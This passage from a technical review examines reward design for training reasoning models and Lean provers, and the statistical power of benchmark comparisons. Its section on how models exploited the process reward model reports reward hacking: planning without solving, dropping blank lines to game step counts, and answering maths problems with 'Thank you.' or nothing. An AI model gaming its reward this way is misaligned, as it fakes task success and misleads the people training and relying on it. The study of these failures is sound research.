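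### Adding up scores or taking the lowest

Under summation, each step's return is its own score plus all later scores. PURE instead finds the lowest-scoring step in the solution and gives its score to that step and every earlier one. Later steps get 0.

Here is an invented solution whose third step is wrong. The lower rows add a fifth step that restates something true:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 | Step 5 (padding) |
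|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Sum, without padding | 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 | |
| Minimum, without padding | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | |
| Sum, with padding | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Minimum, with padding | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Under summation, the useless fifth step adds 0.9 to the credit of every earlier step, and even the mistake gets positive credit. The minimum stays at −0.7 however many good steps the model adds. The baseline that training subtracts from these figures does not remove the padded solution's advantage under summation.

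Cheng and colleagues show the same effect in a nine-step response from their own training. The first three steps planned a solution and the other six tried to carry it out, with several errors. The summation method gave the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave all six solution steps negative credit. A model trained on such examples learns to plan without solving anything. The minimum method discouraged all nine steps, and discouraged the first wrong step most.

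Taking the minimum step score also introduces a bias. If the PRM scores one good step too low, a correct solution can look bad, and this is more likely in long solutions.

### The PURE runs

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, slightly above the previous best of 56.5, so the failures are not obviously due to a weak PRM. This gives some support to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), which argues that developers should judge PRMs by their effect on the model being trained.

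The team trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One reward used only the PRM, and another used only a check of the final answer, worth 1 or 0. The mixture used the PRM on every problem and the answer check on a random tenth of them. These are average pass@1 scores on five benchmarks, with the minimum method wherever the reward includes the PRM:

| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Answer check only | PRM and 10% answer checks |
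|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The mixture did best on all three models. Its headline average of 53.3% is 5 points above that of the answer check alone, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which it scored 82.5% against 60%. On the other four benchmarks, its lead averages only 0.6 points. The leads on the other two models are smaller overall (3.8 and 2.7 points) but do not depend on AMC23.

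The reported scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they overstate the final performance of any run that later got worse. *Stop Summation* also lists the same five benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-7B twice, once as PRM only and once as the mixture, so one label may be wrong.

The difference between the two ways of combining scores is much larger. With summation, both the PRM-only run and the mixture collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 their average scores had fallen to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Summation rewarded extra solution steps, and the small share of answer checks in the mixture did not prevent the collapse.

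With the minimum, both runs stayed stable for more than 200 steps. They needed about 30% as many steps as the run with answer checks alone to reach the same accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark. But around step 270 of the PRM-only run, the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every PRM-only experiment and consider it inevitable with current PRMs.

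### How the models exploited the PRM

The planning habit was the first of three exploits. One model was asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12. It listed seven steps of advice about trigonometric identities and never calculated a value.

Another exploit arose because one version of the method subtracted an average step score as a baseline at every step, which penalized solutions with more steps. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a minimum score of 0.5. The first step of a two-step solution gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while the first step of an eight-step solution gets 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The PRM treated blank lines as the boundaries between steps, so the model stopped writing blank lines. In one example it wrote a long geometry solution as a single step and got √545 instead of 30. A baseline that did not depend on the number of steps fixed this.

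The third exploit ended the PRM-only runs. The model answered mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The PRM scores each step from the text before it, so it could not account for the lack of a solution afterward. Taking the minimum step score does not prevent this, because a response with no mathematics has no bad step to lower its score.

Training can still collapse when the reward includes an answer check. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward model (PRM) in one run on Qwen2.5-7B that combined PRM and answer-check rewards. At step 361, some responses became long and highly repetitive but still received full reward from the answer check because their answers were right. Training collapsed by step 365. Scoring repetitive responses 0 did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

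### PRIME: a scorer that keeps learning

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoided step labels altogether. Their method, PRIME, trains a scorer only on whether whole responses are right, then extracts a reward for every token:

token reward = 0.05 × log(scorer's probability of the token ÷ reference model's probability)

If the scorer gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the reward is about 0.035. If the probabilities are reversed, it is about −0.035. Training adjusts the scorer so that the total reward is high for right responses and low for wrong ones. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this technique and found that adding step labels did not improve results further.

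PRIME can update its scorer throughout training because the answer checks this requires are already part of the outcome reward. A frozen scorer, prepared on 500,000 extra examples, was good at telling right responses from wrong ones at first but became steadily worse as the model changed, while scorers that kept learning became more accurate.

Cui and colleagues started from a fine-tuned 7B model that averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. They compared PRIME with the outcome reward alone under four training algorithms, each after 240 steps:

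| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% | 4.1 |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% | 3.6 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% | 1.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% | 1.7 |

PRIME mainly used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others. With RLOO, PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to match the outcome-only run's training reward. PRIME's better-known gain of 15.1 points is the difference between the model before reinforcement learning and the model after 592 steps, so it includes the benefit of the outcome reward.

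The gain is smallest with GRPO, the algorithm most provers use. More than half of that gain comes from the 2024 AIME, where the score rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. Scores fell on two of the seven benchmarks. The outcome reward for a program is the share of tests it passes, so this reward is not strictly binary.

PRIME is still good evidence that learned step rewards can help. It also complicates the case against summation, because it sums its token rewards and its training did not collapse. One likely reason is that PRIME trains the total to predict whether the answer is right. If the model learns to raise the total with padding that doesn't produce more right answers, the next update to the scorer can correct this. PURE's PRM scores each step separately, so the sum of its scores isn't trained to predict whether the answer is right. PRIME also checked the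 answer to every problem, and Cui and colleagues did not test which of these differences kept training stable.

### Step-GRPO: one score for the whole solution

*Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) used a frozen PRM but combined its step scores into one reward for the whole solution. It added rewards for a correct answer and correct format, weighting the answer 4, the PRM 3 and the format 1.

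The PRM part is a weighted average of the step scores, divided by a quantity that grows slowly with the number of steps. The paper describes the weights as emphasizing critical steps, but the formula gives more weight to early steps and to steps with high scores. For four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted average before the length adjustment is 0.88, and it would be only 0.89 if the third step had scored 0.9. A bad step barely lowers this average, whereas it would set the score if the minimum were used, so the reward depends mainly on the answer check to catch a serious mistake. The length adjustment discourages padding. A 20-step solution gets about 60% as much PRM reward as a four-step solution with the same average.

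Li and colleagues applied this to a 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.7% to 36.7%, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 48.3% to 52.5%. Its AIME responses shrank from about 11,800 tokens to 2,800. The training cost about $38, while some of the compared models cost more than $1,000.

These gains are relative to the model before reinforcement learning. The main rule-based comparison used a reward that also depended on length, and the paper has no run with a plain binary reward. Its evidence for better reasoning is a rise in PRM score from 0.24 to 0.31 on AIME, which is hard to interpret because training rewarded high PRM scores. The low cost is an advantage, but it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from scoring steps.

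### Physics-R1: five components against one

A dense reward can also go wrong without a learned scorer. Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, trained an 8B model to solve physics problems with diagrams, using either a binary reward for the final answer or a sum of five components:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 |
| Answer in the required box | 0.10 |
| Recognizable units | 0.15 |
| A fraction that algebra software can parse | 0.20 |
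| Violation of energy or momentum conservation | −0.25 |

The total reward cannot exceed 1, so good units or algebra add nothing to the score of a correct boxed answer, while a wrong answer can receive up to 0.45. A success-gated bonus works the other way, because it is added only when the answer is correct.

Yang compared the two rewards after 60 steps, with the same random seed. The last column gives the average and standard deviation of three binary runs:

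| Open-ended benchmark | Before training | Five components | Binary | Binary, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 23.3% | 32.2% | 39.6% ± 6.4 |
| OlympiadBench physics | 39.3% | 40.5% | 45.4% | 46.2% ± 1.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 19.2% | 25.6% | 26.3% ± 1.7 |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3% | 37.7% | 37.0% | 34.5% ± 3.6 |

The binary reward beat the five-component reward by 8.9, 4.9 and 6.4 points on three benchmarks and trailed it by 0.7 on the fourth. On multiple-choice questions, the five-component reward was ahead by at most 0.6 points. Only one run used the five components, so chance may have affected these results. The PhysReason result is the least reliable because the binary runs varied widely there. The gaps on OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A are more convincing because they are more than three times the spread between binary runs.

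Yang recommends the binary reward because the model can earn the extra components without solving the problem. In Yang's example, the right answer is 19.6 newtons and four of eight attempts find it. The other four score as follows, with advantages recalculated from the listed rewards:

| Wrong attempt | Five-component reward | Advantage | Advantage with binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1 |
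| 42.0, with a fraction only | 0.30 | −0.83 | −1 |
| 19.8, with units only | 0.25 | −0.96 | −1 |
| No answer | 0 | −1.59 | −1 |

An answer of 42.0 gets a higher reward than an answer of 19.8, even though 19.8 is only about 1% too high. If all the attempts in a group were wrong, the best-formatted one would get a positive advantage. Yang found that the extra components changed the order of 14.3% of within-group pairs of attempts, and 87% of those changes were among wrong attempts.

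Yang also argues that a binary reward gives the advantages the greatest possible variance. This argument is weaker, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a variance of 1 under any reward that differs between attempts. The explanation about wrong answers is more persuasive, but Yang did not remove the components one at a time, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the harm.

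Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found a large benefit from a different rule-based reward. They trained a 0.5B model on GSM8K and rewarded it for the share of its calculations that matched a reference solution. It reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% when the reward was based only on the final answer. Unlike Yang's components, this reward depends on the intermediate results needed for the problem. However, few training sets for harder mathematics have a reference for every step.

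Even so, the model's solutions were too long, differing from the reference length by an average of 6.5 steps on 45 test questions. Another language model judged only 22% of them logically valid, against 40% for the outcome-only model. When the two rewards were combined with 90% of the weight on matching steps, accuracy was 61.1% and validity rose to 60%, but with 10% on matching steps, accuracy was 49.3%, below the outcome-only result. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflicted, but they report only one run for each mixture.

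### Step-level credit inside a binary reward

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that when attempts share a beginning, a binary reward does not treat every step of an attempt alike, though it appears to. They first made the argument in September 2025.

Take the earlier theorem that x = w, and suppose a prover makes four attempts:

| Attempt | First tactic | Result | Advantage |
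|---|---|---|---|
| A | `apply Eq.trans h₁` | verified | +1 |
| B | `apply Eq.trans h₁` | verified | +1 |
| C | `apply Eq.trans h₁` | failed | −1 |
| D | `apply Eq.trans h₂` | failed | −1 |

Three attempts choose h₁, and their advantages add up to +1. The fourth chooses h₂ and has an advantage of −1. All four attempts begin with `apply Eq.trans`, so its advantages add up to 0. GRPO therefore reinforces h₁, the correct choice, even though attempt C chose it and failed.

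In general, the total advantage of a shared beginning is:

number of attempts that share it × (their mean reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation

GRPO thus behaves as if each shared beginning had a step score equal to the average reward of the attempts that continue from it. A developer could get a similar estimate by running new attempts from every step, but this would take much more compute. The proof applies to trainers that average the loss by token and make one update per batch.

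Attempts at the same problem often begin the same way. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5B model on mathematics questions with groups of six attempts, 99.8% of the groups contained at least two with the same opening. That figure includes even overlaps of a few words, but the overlaps grew longer during training. Attempts by provers that write only Lean code may share whole tactics, while attempts by provers that reason at length first will usually have diverged long before the proof begins.

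A binary reward gives some information about individual steps wherever attempts with different results share a beginning, so it is somewhat inaccurate to call it sparse on the grounds that it gives none. But this information disappears when every attempt fails, which is the case that rewards for failed attempts are meant to address.

Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in the hidden credit. In one of their examples, three of six attempts share a beginning and score 1, 0 and 0, while the others score 0.5 each. The three attempts average less than the full group, so training discourages their shared beginning three times, although it led to the best attempt. Their remedy divides each token's update by the number of attempts that share it. This raised average accuracy in three of four comparisons on small models. The largest gain was from 48.4% to 55.8%, but the standard GRPO run in that comparison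 had finished below its starting model's 51.8%.

Discouraging such a beginning does the most harm when a user can make hundreds of attempts. The same is true of discouraging the rare proofs that He and colleagues tried to preserve.

### Which of these problems can occur in Lean

The late exploitation in PURE and the declining accuracy of PRIME's frozen scorer both depend on a learned scorer that makes mistakes. Lean's check of a tactic does not become less accurate as the prover changes, so neither result is direct evidence against using Lean's feedback. PRIME's gains do not carry over directly to Lean's feedback either, because they depend on a learned estimate of whether an answer will be right.

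Combining scores can cause problems even when every score is accurate. If each valid tactic earned 1 and a trainer added up the scores, a prover could increase its reward by repeating `have : True := trivial`. Kim and Yun's run with returns did not collapse, but their method gave no positive scores in failed proofs. Yang's result also applies to Lean, since a reward for stating lemmas or using certain tactics could rank failed proofs by features that have little to do with solving the theorem.

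Taking the minimum would prevent this padding but would also remove most of the partial credit. If valid tactics score 1 and invalid ones score 0, the minimum is 1 only when every tactic is valid, which is close to the binary reward. It would be easier to exploit than the binary reward, because a proof that stops after one valid tactic also scores 1. The trainer would still need Lean to check the complete proof to rule that out.

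## How large a difference the prover benchmarks can detect

Most differences between binary and dense rewards in Lean are one or two percentage points, which is only a few theorems. A single comparison on miniF2F-test or ProofNet-test cannot reliably distinguish a gain that small from chance. Under reasonable assumptions, detecting a true two-point gain would take about 1,700 problems, and ruling out luck in training would take several runs with each reward.

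### Standard errors and paired tests

A benchmark contains only some of the problems its makers could have chosen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measures the resulting uncertainty with the standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from the score on an unlimited supply of similar problems. For a pass rate p on n problems:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

At a pass rate of 57%, close to the scores of Kim and Yun's models, the standard error on miniF2F-test is 3.2 points. At a pass rate of 18% on ProofNet-test, it is 2.8 points. Two models tested on separate sets of 244 miniF2F problems would have to differ by almost 9 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

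Testing both models on the same problems is more precise, because an unusually hard set of problems lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. The only informative problems are those that one model proves and the other does not. Call these wins and losses for the new reward. If the two models were equally good, each such problem would be as likely to be a win as a loss. The sign test calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction:

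| Wins | Losses | Net gain on miniF2F-test | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 3 problems (1.2 points) | 66% |
| 3 | 0 | 3 problems (1.2 points) | 25% |
| 6 | 0 | 6 problems (2.5 points) | 3% |
| 12 | 3 | 9 problems (3.7 points) | 4% |

Twelve wins are fairly strong evidence if there are three losses, but weak evidence if there are nine. A net gain of three problems cannot pass the 5% test, whatever the numbers of wins and losses. The smallest net gain that can pass is six problems, and only if there are no losses. No bonus in *Leanabell-Prover-V2* changed the score by more than three problems.

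This test needs the result on each problem, which is why *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, takes a table of individual results as input. Readers can rarely run the test themselves, because prover papers usually publish only total scores.

### What the reported spreads measure

A prover's score could change if its developers sampled new proofs from the same trained model, retrained the model with a new random seed, or tested it on other problems. The spreads reported in the Lean papers mostly measure the variation from sampling new proofs.

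Kim and Yun probably report standard deviations of this kind. They do not state how many evaluations they ran, but nearly all their ProofNet-test averages, when converted to the number of problems solved, are multiples of one third, which suggests three evaluations per model. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* lists standard deviations for several other teams' provers, mostly between 0.4 and 0.7 points on miniF2F-test, but gives none for its own models.

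These spreads are small because most theorems are either easy or nearly impossible for a given model within 32 attempts. A standard deviation of 0.6 points is about 1.5 problems, which implies that two evaluations of the same model would differ on only about four of the 244 problems.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains why repeating an evaluation on the same problems doesn't show how much the scores would change on different ones. Suppose model A correctly answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and model B answers 52, and both always give the same answers. Repeating the test would show no variation. But on another 100 questions, each score could easily change by five, so B's lead is very weak evidence that B is better. Retraining the models and testing them on the same questions would not reveal this uncertainty either.

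Averaging over repeated answers still helps, especially in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that without pairing or averaging, a difference between two typical models must reach about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Either method alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

For provers, the average success rate per attempt can be the wrong measure for comparing rewards, because the reward that does best with one attempt may do worse with many. A team could instead estimate pass@32 from several hundred attempts per theorem, which reduces the noise without changing what the score measures.

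Published error bars are also often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

### Variation between training runs

The Lean comparisons show little about how much retraining changes a score. In the replication of the unlikeliness experiment, two nearly identical settings of one method differed by 4.5 points at pass@256, which hints at the size of the effect. The best measurements of this effect come from other tasks.

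*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three runs per setting. The standard deviations were about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7B model and less than 0.5 for a 32B model, and the settings kept the same order with every seed. *SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3B model to answer questions using search, with five seeds. The standard deviation was 0.8 points for the average over all its benchmarks, but between 2.2 and 2.8 on a benchmark with only 125 questions. Some of that larger variation comes from the benchmark's small size.

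Variation of this size can reverse a comparison between rewards. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, and repeated each run with three seeds. It compared them on a measure called behavioral dependence:

| Seed | Accuracy reward | Faithfulness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 | +0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| 3 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

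With only the second seed, the faithfulness reward would have seemed far better. With only the third, it would have seemed worse.

Supervised training can vary just as much. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35B model three times using adapters, a method Kim and Yun also used. Changing only the seed affected the results more than any data or training recipe change the team tested.

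The problem also predates language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 2021 work on agents that play Atari games, in which comparing raw averages of five runs per game made useless changes look beneficial more than half the time.

Three runs are much better than one, but they are too few to measure the variation between runs precisely, as *DyJR* (2026) notes about its own repeated runs. Kim and Yun appear to have trained each of their two starting models only once with each reward. If the rewards were equally good, the new one would still lead on both models a quarter of the time by chance, so its lead in seven of eight comparisons is weaker evidence than it looks.

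### Unequal tuning and selection on the test set

Researchers often spend more effort tuning a new method than tuning the baseline. Kim and Yun tried several penalties, time limits and ways of assigning credit for their own reward, but they list only one setting for the binary reward. They tested the time limits only with the combined reward, then used a 15-second limit in both kinds of run.

The researchers measured all these variations on miniF2F-test and ProofNet-test, the same benchmarks used for the main results. If they used those scores to choose the final settings, the reported gain is probably too high. Suppose ten versions of a reward are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten would typically score about 1.5 points above their mean, which is slightly more than the full method's largest lead over binary training.

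The full method leads binary training by an average of about 1.0 point over the four STP results. As a rough check on selection among versions, the average lead of all nine versions in the control runs, including the full method, is only about 0.2 points. That average probably understates the benefit, since some versions left out parts that may help. Kim and Yun did avoid another kind of selection by reporting each run's final checkpoint instead of its best one.

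The imbalance in *Leanabell-Prover-V2* may go the other way, because the team tried each bonus at only one weight.

Reported gains can easily disappear when models are given the same test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated several models that other teams had built by applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5B DeepSeek model. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the new tests, their three models scored between 29% and 31% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 29% for the starting model. Most of the other models showed no meaningful gain either, although one, DeepScaleR, clearly improved.

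Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation runs on small benchmarks, with sampling settings tuned separately for each model. They found that running the same model on different computer clusters could change its AIME score by up to 8 points. The AIME has only 30 problems, so scores on miniF2F-test should vary less, but teams should still evaluate the models trained with each reward on the same hardware and software.

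### Errors, leakage and saturation in miniF2F

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found that 13 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F were impossible to prove as stated, so a perfect prover could score at most 94.7% on the original version. Another 85 were easier than the competition problems they were meant to represent, 45 of them much easier. When the researchers corrected the statements, the scores of five provers fell by 5 to 10 points.

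Other benchmarks have similar faults. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* (2026) have fixed 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics.

These errors affect both rewards in a comparison, so they are unlikely to create a large false difference between them. They do make the test less sensitive, because no prover can solve an unprovable problem. The simplified problems could also favor a reward that encourages short, automated proofs over one that encourages longer arguments.

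Comparing scores across papers is riskier. Ospanov and colleagues measured 65.2% for the 7B Kimina model on the original test problems, while *Leanabell-Prover-V2* lists 63.1%. That five-problem gap is larger than the effect of any Leanabell bonus. Ospanov and colleagues used a newer version of Lean, which may explain part of the gap.

Models may also have seen miniF2F's problems or proofs in training, because the benchmark has been public since 2021. The evidence for this leakage is weak. Ospanov and colleagues suspect it in models that translate problems into Lean, because two specialized translators did worse on the corrected problems while a general-purpose model did better. They did not show the same for provers. Leakage into a shared starting model would affect training with both rewards, but neither could improve results on a theorem the model had already memorized. The corrected benchmark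 comes with complete proofs, which will make leakage more likely in future models.

miniF2F is too easy to detect improvements in the strongest provers of 2026. Leanstral 1.5 solves every problem, presumably on a corrected version, and even slightly weaker provers fail too few. If a baseline proves 239 of the 244 problems, a model trained with a new reward could prove the other five as well and still not reach the six wins that the sign test requires.

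Researchers can avoid saturation by using smaller models, which also makes repeated runs affordable. But their results may not carry over to larger models, as DeepSeek found in its early work on R1. On the same training set, a weaker prover fails every attempt at more of the theorems, so a reward that extracts information from failures has more chances to help. Developers of a stronger prover could reduce this difference by choosing harder theorems.

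### How many problems or runs a two-point gain requires

Miller gives a formula for the number of problems a comparison needs. Suppose we accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting a true gain. For one pass-or-fail result per model on each problem, the formula becomes:

problems needed = 7.85 × (d − gain²) ÷ gain²

Here d is the share of problems on which the two models get different results. For a true gain of two points, or 0.02:

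| Share of problems with different results | Problems needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 970 |
| 8.6% (21 of 244, as with 12 wins and 9 losses) | 1,680 |
| 15% | 2,940 |
| 24.5% (Wang's rule of thumb at a 57% pass rate) | 4,800 |

Wang's figure is for models that each give one answer per question. Two provers trained from the same starting model and tested at pass@32 should disagree less often, so 1,000 to 3,000 problems seems a reasonable range. We can't narrow the range further without the individual results.

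If two provers get different results on 8.6% of the problems in miniF2F-test, a true two-point gain would be statistically significant at the 5% level only about a fifth of the time. To be significant, the measured gain would have to be at least 3.7 points. A team that published only its significant results would therefore overstate the benefit.

Averaging several evaluations of each model reduces the number of problems needed to detect a given difference. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

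Prover teams could also test models on new training theorems. He and colleagues did this by counting how many of 9,600 theorems each model proved the first time it saw them. If two models' results differed on 8.6% of those theorems, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be only 0.3 points. The unlikeliness reward's lead of 0.6 points in that experiment is more informative than the same lead on miniF2F-test, although it comes from one run per reward.

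With one training run per reward, even a benchmark of 10,000 problems could show only that one trained model is better than the other, and the difference might come from the random seed rather than the reward. Detecting a two-point difference between rewards takes about six runs per reward if the standard deviation of scores between runs, including the noise from sampling proofs, is one point, and about 17 if it is two points. These estimates assume the same false-positive risk and chance of detection as before, and they apply only to the problems in the benchmark.

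At 21 to 23 hours per run, six runs with each of Kim and Yun's two rewards would take their machine about eleven days.
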